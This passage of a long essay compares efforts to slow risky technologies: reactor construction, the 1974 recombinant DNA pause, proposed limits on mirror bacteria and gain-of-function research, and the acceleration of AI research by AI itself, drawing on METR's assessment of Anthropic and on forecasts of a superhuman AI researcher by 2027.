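The effect on risk is mixed for reactors. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and replaces coal avoids about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Delaying 100 such reactors by ten years adds about 8 gigatonnes of emissions, close to what all renewables avoided in 2025. Coal smoke also kills people every year. But nobody can observe how many more reactors countries would have built at lower cost, or how many would have replaced coal.

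More reactors would also have meant more chances for an accident. Accidents have become less frequent, but Liu and colleagues warn that a disaster on the scale of Fukushima remains possible. Some of the rules that slowed construction probably made each reactor safer, but the cost studies don't estimate how many accidents those rules prevented.

Even a severe reactor accident does most of its damage in one region, so nuclear weapons matter more for global catastrophic risk. Reactors, and the plants that enrich uranium for their fuel, can supply material for bombs. Slow construction may have kept these technologies out of some countries, though the cost studies don't include an estimate of that either. An extra reactor in France, which already had the bomb, would have added little to the danger, but the first enrichment plant in a country without nuclear weapons could add much more, even if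 it never supplied many reactors.

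## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: research that scientists chose to slow

Biologists have twice called for restraint because they thought their research could be dangerous. In 1974 they paused some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and in December 2024 a group of scientists asked the world not to create bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. Both were deliberate efforts, unlike the slowdown in reactor construction, which nobody planned. In this section, speed means how soon scientists carry out a particular kind of experiment.

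### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1973 Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and colleagues in California showed that a bacterium carrying a foreign gene copies it every time it divides. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, so biologists worried that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment for this reason. He had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*.

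In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The scientists asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The pause was to last until an international meeting had discussed the hazards, and no laboratory is known to have broken it.

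The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Its purpose was to review progress and discuss how to deal with the potential hazards, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 140 people came, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger of each experiment. These precautions included physical containment, with barriers such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait longer, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

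In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned several kinds of experiment. An institution that ignored them risked losing its NIH funding.

NIH began relaxing the guidelines in January 1979, and by 1982 most experiments needed no special approval. By then, years of work had caused no known illness, and safety tests had been reassuring. In one test, researchers gave mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not catch the virus.

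### Why it held, and what it cost

Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and the people who had invented the method were among those asking for the pause, so nobody who complied fell behind them. Most of the researchers depended on public grants. NIH and the National Science Foundation also paid for the Asilomar meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences. The request was easy to follow because it named two kinds of experiment and a meeting early the next year. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the techniques had no practical application yet, so no company was losing sales.

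Some of the paused work could restart seven months after the letter, following the Asilomar meeting. The American guidelines took 23 months, and some research on tumour viruses had to wait about four and a half years, until the rules were relaxed in 1979. Because of the rules, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene in 1978 had to take its materials to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. The company Genentech beat the team that year with a gene assembled from chemicals, which the guidelines treated as safer. American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982.

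In hindsight, most of the feared experiments were safe, so the pause may have prevented no harm. But nobody knew that in 1974, and for most of the field, seven months to two years was a modest delay to accept in order to find out before the experiments became routine.

Asilomar's organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, which looks like a serious omission. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building up a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting, but it had no inspection system, and the guidelines attached to American grants did not apply to Soviet weapons laboratories.

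Critics also objected that the public had no say. Journalists attended the meeting, but scientists made the decisions. Later in 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, delayed the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a board of local residents had heard the evidence. The board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The process took about seven months, no longer than the scientists' own pause.

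### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. No mirror bacterium exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse every molecule at once. One could come only from a laboratory.

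In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), thirty-eight scientists, several of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should. They explained that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so humans, animals and plants might all fail to fight off a mirror bacterium, and infections could be lethal. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly fail against mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment like an invasive species.

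Adamala and colleagues did not expect safeguards to be enough. The Asilomar approach of using weakened bacteria would not be secure, because someone could later remove the weakness. Even the most secure laboratories have accidents. Drugs might save some patients but could not be used to treat whole ecosystems. The likely benefits of mirror bacteria are small compared with these risks. Mirror-image molecules may make long-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria.

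Creating a mirror bacterium would be a transition risk, and if the bacterium escaped, it could create a state risk that people had no way to end. Scientists could run cautious experiments with recombinant DNA and relax the rules when nothing went wrong, but they might not be able to test a mirror bacterium this way.

The 38 scientists called their analysis uncertain, said most of them had started out sceptical, and invited counterarguments. Unless strong evidence of safety appears, they want a ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and controls on certain components needed to make them. They would let research on mirror-image medicines continue, along with most work on building ordinary cells from scratch.

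### How far off it is

Adamala and colleagues judged that the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives ten to 30 years. Experts at a roundtable convened by the British government in January 2025 leaned towards "at least decades", according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading scientist at a Japanese meeting in September 2025 thought even 100 years might not be enough.

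Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, estimate that a concerted programme costing $500 million to $1 billion might bring these dates forward. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to build mirror cells. As recently as 2019, however, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, towards designing and building them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

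The response window is therefore probably at least ten years, and it would have been over 40 if people had acted on the earliest warnings, which Ireland dates to 1992. Governments funded the work for the next 32 years before anyone carried out a thorough assessment in 2024.

### Support and dissent

Official bodies have mostly sided with the 38, though their recommendations are not binding. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the main findings of their analysis in 2025, according to Cuéllar and colleagues. The British roundtable wanted to prevent replicating mirror organisms but warned that stopping all research would deprive Britain of useful medicines and the ability to manage the risk. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*. The World Health Organization, in *Questions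 and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), judged that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and has few foreseeable benefits. A month later, in March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China whose group makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, accepts a ban on creating anything that endangers health or the environment. He considers limits on basic research premature, because a mirror organism is far beyond present science and the molecules are already useful in drug development. He proposes waiting for a checkpoint, when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Making a mirror version would be much harder,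 so he expects there would still be time to regulate.

Others question how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. The evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa told a Japanese symposium that mirror bacteria could not exchange genes with natural life and would therefore adapt slowly, making a global threat less likely. New modelling covered in Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Fujiwara and colleagues report that most participants at a meeting of Japan's society for cell synthesis research saw no problem in creating mirror entities that people could control, such as fragile artificial cells kept in a laboratory.

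These arguments lower the probability of the worst case but do not show that it is negligible. The British roundtable concluded that nobody knows how far a reduced ability to cause disease would offset a mirror bacterium's ability to evade immune systems. The direct way to find out is to make one, which is the experiment in dispute. However, researchers can test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and the results could raise or lower the estimates.

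Whether Zhu's checkpoint would come early enough depends on how long it takes to make rules. If it came eight years before the first mirror bacterium, there would be time for something like the American recombinant DNA guidelines, which took two years, but not for something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came 24 years after the Chicago scientists proposed international nuclear control in 1944. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) also warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that there are few reliable early signs to wait for. They recommend starting slow measures such as treaties and legislation now. That seems the better course, because governments can drop a treaty negotiation more easily than they can recall a released organism.

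### Pathogen research, where the benefits are disputed

Scientists find it harder to agree on restraint when an experiment might also save lives. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin created versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Research that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, as these experiments did, is called gain-of-function research. Supporters argue that the results show which mutations to watch for in nature and help scientists prepare vaccines, while critics argue that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

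Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The funding pause affected 21 projects at first, though NIH later let ten of them continue. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

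After three years, the two sides still disagreed. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1% and a 9.5% chance of causing one. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, replied with an estimate millions of times lower. People who accept the higher figures will want the experiments stopped unless the benefits are enormous, while those who agree with Fouchier will think the pause wasted three years.

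Policy has remained unstable. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also suspended such funding in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy, which was due within 120 days. A policy drawn up in 2024 had been due to take effect that week. The order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money.

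### When restraint holds

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Enhanced pathogens, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A few laboratories | Nobody yet | Specialist virus laboratories |
| Benefit of going ahead | Large but years away | Small, mostly available by other means | Disputed |
| Who asked for restraint | Leaders of the field | Leaders of the field | The government |
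| What they asked for | A pause on two kinds of experiment | A lasting ban with unsettled limits | No federal funds, with no end date |

Restraint is easier with mirror bacteria than in the other two cases because almost nobody loses much by not making them. Participants at the Japanese meeting cited human cloning as a rare example of a lasting international ban, and noted that cloning's benefits were also limited. A programme to make mirror bacteria, costing hundreds of millions of dollars, would need a large funder, and there are few enough large funders to persuade them not to support it.

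Restraint on mirror bacteria will get harder to maintain, though, because it would have to last indefinitely while the necessary tools get cheaper. The 1974 pause had to last only seven months. The UN board warned, in a passage Ireland quotes, that continued progress could increase the range of people able to attempt making mirror bacteria. The limits are also unsettled, and most researchers at the Japanese meeting resisted red lines once they imagined their own work on the wrong side. Voluntary restraint may therefore be enough for the next few years, but probably not once a small laboratory can afford the work.

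### Differential technology development

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence which technologies came first. For example, defences against a new weapon should be in place before many countries can build it.

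Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed this into a principle for governments and funders. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three types that reduce it:

| Type | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Makes a risky technology less dangerous | Weakened bacteria for recombinant DNA experiments |
| Defensive technology | Protects people from a risky technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus |
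| Substitute technology | Provides a similar benefit with less risk | Solar panels in place of coal plants |

To apply the principle, a funder has to predict whether a technology will raise or lower risk, and whether its money will change when the technology arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that funders can sometimes predict both. Paying for even a very useful vaccine achieves little if companies were about to develop it anyway. Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, paid for factories that companies would otherwise have built later.

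Funders have used both halves of the strategy on mirror bacteria. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that in 2019 the American foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding biosecurity research that included mirror life. Several American funders have since confirmed that they won't support attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's public research funder has gone less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

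Researchers have also begun defensive work. The British roundtable noted that existing systems for spotting biological threats could not detect mirror life. A 2026 paper, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, proposes a test based on the handedness of the light that molecules emit. Making mirror-image medicines chemically is a substitute technology because it removes the main practical reason for wanting mirror bacteria.

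### Three objections

Many technologies are hard to sort into protective and harmful because they can be both. Chemists who get better at making mirror-image medicines also bring mirror organisms somewhat closer. Supporters of differential development reply that funders can sort individual projects and products instead of whole fields. The British roundtable did this when it separated single molecules from anything able to replicate, and it suggested limits that would still allow medicines. This approach works when the useful research stops before the dangerous step, but it fails for the ferret experiments, because the result that might help a vaccine maker could also help someone build a weapon.

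A second difficulty is that people predict the effects of technology badly. In their book *Regenesis* (2012), George Church and Ed Regis presented mirror life as safely self-contained because it would not interact with other organisms. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the same property later became the main reason for alarm, and Church was among the 38 scientists who signed the warning. Experts made the opposite mistake with recombinant DNA, fearing experiments that proved harmless. The technology scholar David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in 1980: a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, it is hard to change.

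The usual reply is to choose reversible restrictions and keep revising them. NIH did this with recombinant DNA, relaxing its rules within three years. Participants at the Japanese meeting were less confident, and argued from the history of genetic modification that rules are hard to remove. Some rules have been relaxed and others have persisted, so it makes sense to give each restriction a review date and list the evidence that would justify lifting it. Mistakenly delaying research by a few years also does less harm than mistakenly releasing an organism that nobody can contain.

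The remaining objection is that others may continue the research. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people might pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk or think it could be used as a weapon. The Soviet programme shows that a government can send scientists to a safety meeting while building weapons. At the Japanese meeting, one speaker recalled that AI development intensified after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

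One answer is to put more effort into protection, which a country can do without anyone else's consent. This works well for most pathogens, because better vaccines and detectors help whether or not a rival cooperates. It works less well for mirror bacteria, because Adamala and colleagues expect countermeasures to protect only a fraction of what the bacteria would threaten. Prevention therefore has to include every country able to do the research. Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to approach China first, share risk assessments openly and promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects that others are trying. The United States would give up much less by making this promise than it would have by giving up the atomic bomb in 1945, because the bomb gave its owner an advantage over other countries, whereas an escaped mirror bacterium would also threaten the country that made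 it.

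## AI research done by AI: a technology that speeds up its own development

Unlike a laboratory that decides not to make mirror bacteria, an AI company that held back would lose customers and its lead over rivals. AI can also do some of the research that improves it, which is unusual for a technology. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, which could do the same, in a process he called an "intelligence explosion".

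Recursive self-improvement is the current term for AI systems helping to develop better AI systems, which then help more. This can start as soon as AI does a useful part of the research, well before a machine is better than people at everything. Speed here means how fast a company's models improve on an index that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

### The inputs to AI progress

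Developers improve models by using more training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or better algorithms, which get more out of each calculation. They also need training data, researchers to find better algorithms, and compute for experiments that test the researchers' ideas.

Effective compute, a common measure of overall progress, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given date, was growing by a factor of four to five a year. It also estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given performance to roughly a third each year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year. Companies publish much less about their data and experiment compute.

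The money available for compute has been growing at an increasing rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

AI speeds up only some of these inputs. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI can do research work but doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. Linch adds that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have taken half the time. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into production plants, which would still have had to work.

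### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises estimates by a team at METR. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed.

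| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI scores, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025. A slow baseline makes later growth look faster.

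METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of its conclusions matched his own. The doubling therefore looks credible, but readers have to rely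 on METR's judgement more than they would with a published measurement.

A factor of two matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

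### What AI does in the laboratory

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures on the company's own research work. AECI instead covers the resulting models.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Same level | 8 times as much in the second quarter |
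| How much faster Claude makes a small training program run | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% six months earlier | 76% in May |
| How often Claude suggests a better next research step than the researcher did | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April |

The amount of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges, because more code isn't necessarily better code. The third row is stronger evidence, because Anthropic gave each new model the same program to speed up and the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. But tasks like this suit AI best, with a fixed goal and a result that a computer can check.

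For the last row, Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, so the models had an unusually good chance of doing better. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided which suggestion was better. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that they choose research directions better than people do.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are the weakest evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. By October, informal emoji polls of staff averaged about 12 times. In a May review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

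OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, have also taken on more research. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. It also says that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

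### From twice the progress to ten times the research labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be helping researchers by a factor of about ten. The estimate has a wide margin of error.

The first step is to convert the speedup in overall progress into a speedup in algorithms. Cotra assumes that AI has not made training compute grow any faster, so all the extra progress must come from algorithms. If algorithms used to supply a share s of progress, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for total progress to double. That is 3 times as fast if the share was one half, and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

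The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need experiment compute to test their ideas, and AI has not provided more of that either. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × L^a × K^(1−a)

Here L is effective research labour, K is experiment compute and a is the weight on labour. Cotra assumes equal weights, so a is one half. Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by only about 41%, and making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

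The weights make a large difference:

| Weight on labour | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast | Speed-up from 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8 to 5.2 times | 4.6 times |
| One half | 4 to 9 times | 3.2 times |
| One third | 8 to 27 times | 2.2 times |

If experiment compute matters more than Cotra assumes, the doubling implies that AI already provides even more labour, but further increases in labour will achieve less. The formula may also overstate the effect of extra labour, because it assumes that labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If each idea needs an experiment of fixed size, then once all the chips are in use, more labour helps only by improving the choice of experiments.

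The third step allows for diminishing returns. As in the idea production function for computer chips, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Ordinary growth in hiring and compute used to offset this, but faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a year's worth of ordinary progress makes research 40% harder. After six months at 2.5 times the old speed, algorithms are nine months ahead of schedule and research is about 29% harder than it would have been. Maintaining that speed then takes about 10.4 times the labour, compared with 6.25 times at the start. Cotra reasons in the same way when moving from 4–9 times to about 10.

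Cotra compares a tenfold increase in research labour to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times the staff would speed research up less, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating, and some research has to happen in sequence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly defines a fourfold gain as one that would leave a company indifferent between having AI and having staff who fit four hours of work into each hour. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely when Anthropic published its March survey.

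The staff's own estimate of 12 times is close to Cotra's 10, but this is weak support because the October polls were informal. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 times is right, the same reasoning gives a much smaller result. If algorithms supply half of progress, they would be improving 1.6 times as fast, which would take about 2.6 times the labour because of diminishing returns.

### When the feedback grows and when it fades

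A large speed-up in AI research doesn't necessarily lead to a larger one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI. The loop speeds up only if the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

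In a simple case, a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, this raises the speed of research by 41%. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last as long as it makes further research less than 41% harder. If each doubling makes research 20% harder, the next takes only 85% as long, so successive doublings starting from 12 months take 12, 10.2, 8.6 and 7.3 months. If each makes research 70% harder, they take 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.8 months.

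The threshold at which the feedback sustains itself depends on the weight given to compute. If labour has a weight of one third, doubling it raises speed by only 26%, so the feedback fades unless research gets harder more slowly than that. The feedback is stronger if AI also gets better at choosing experiments, and weaker if some tasks can only be done by people. More chips help in either case, though a company has to divide them between running AI researchers and testing their ideas.

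Past research is an uncertain guide to how quickly AI research gets harder. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for computer chips implies that each doubling of density made research about 15% harder. At that rate, AI's feedback on its own development would grow. Their estimate for the whole US economy implies that each doubling of productivity made research at least eight times harder, which would end the feedback quickly.

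### Forecasts for 2027 and the case for bottlenecks

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 75% example of AI risk, shortened its forecasts after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

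Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. That is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025 that many readers considered extreme. Extending recent trends in several ways gives dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027, and adding an estimate for May 2026 moves the median later.

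The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about its own research. The group's previous model had also given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, even with its most aggressive settings, and the forecasters have not settled why. That is a reason to distrust the precise dates, although the model predicted too little acceleration, not too much.

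The newest evidence on bottlenecks is a METR update published ten days after the forecast, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR tested public models on work relevant to AI research, adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its usual tests, which measure difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

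One reason for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that score well. This works for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder for choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

AI's poor judgement could limit the speed-up even if AI did everything else instantly. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could go at most ten times as fast. Anthropic expects a similar limit with code, because people may not be able to review it as quickly as Claude writes it. In reply to the wider objection that AI lacks the judgement to do research, Anthropic argues that the field rarely advances through brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is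 already good at.

Reliability is another limit. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. The trends implied that frontier models should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's ratios imply an actual figure of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. OpenAI's agents can do much longer tasks at a lower success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

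Some tasks that staff hand over may be impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are, and Anthropic's models may be ahead of the others. But the gap is so large that these explanations probably don't fully account for it. Naam's figures are strong evidence against assuming that benchmark results carry over to ordinary research.

They conflict less with METR's doubling, because an unreliable agent can still save time if a researcher discards its failed attempts and keeps the good ones. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs of them. AI could therefore have doubled the pace while people still supplied the judgement, but the superhuman AI researcher forecast for 2027 would have to supply that judgement itself.

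*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for limits on further acceleration and found no obvious ones for the next year. That is the strongest evidence against the sceptics, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular date for full automation. Full automation in 2027 is still plausible enough to plan for, since forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress as well as overestimated it.

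### Chips, electricity and politics

Some limits come from outside the laboratory. Anthropic accepts that chip factories, electricity grids or the connections between chips could hold AI back even if the models keep improving.

Memory chips are scarce, and AI processors need a lot of memory. New factories take years to build, so the supply of chips can't grow quickly even when prices rise. But the leading AI companies can pay more than most other buyers, so phone makers and smaller AI developers may run short before they do.

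American voters have also opposed data centres in local ballots. Such votes can delay projects or move them to places with less opposition, which slows the growth of compute but doesn't reduce the amount already running. They would slow it more if opposition spread until companies had few good sites left.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models, but they don't slow American companies. They may matter less if Chinese companies can obtain the results of American research. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

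Even if compute stopped growing, progress would at first remain faster than it was before the acceleration. Suppose training compute and algorithms each supplied half of ordinary progress, and algorithms now improve three times as fast, which doubles the total. If training compute stopped growing, overall progress would fall from 2 to 1.5 times its old rate. It would slow further as researchers used up the ideas they could test on their existing chips.

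### Slow adoption and fast capabilities

Federal Reserve researchers found that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Slow adoption can hold back AI development by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. So far it has not, because revenue has grown several-fold each year even without widespread heavy use. A few customers who pay a great deal can finance the next model.

The most dangerous AI capabilities can do harm without being widely adopted, as can a pathogen made in one laboratory. A developer can use a new model to find software flaws or help design the next model before anyone outside the company has access.

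Protection depends on adoption, as is already clear in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find weaknesses in important software. Within weeks it had found more than ten thousand serious or critical ones. Fixing them and getting the fixes to users then became the slowest part of the work. An attacker with a similar model needs only one flaw that somebody has not yet fixed.

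### The response window

Good's argument gave more than 60 years' warning in general terms, but the specific warning has been much shorter. If AI Futures is right, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive within about 14 months of its November 2026 forecast. That is less time than the 23 months between the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and the American guidelines. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, a few months later, and it met its earlier target date for an AI research intern.

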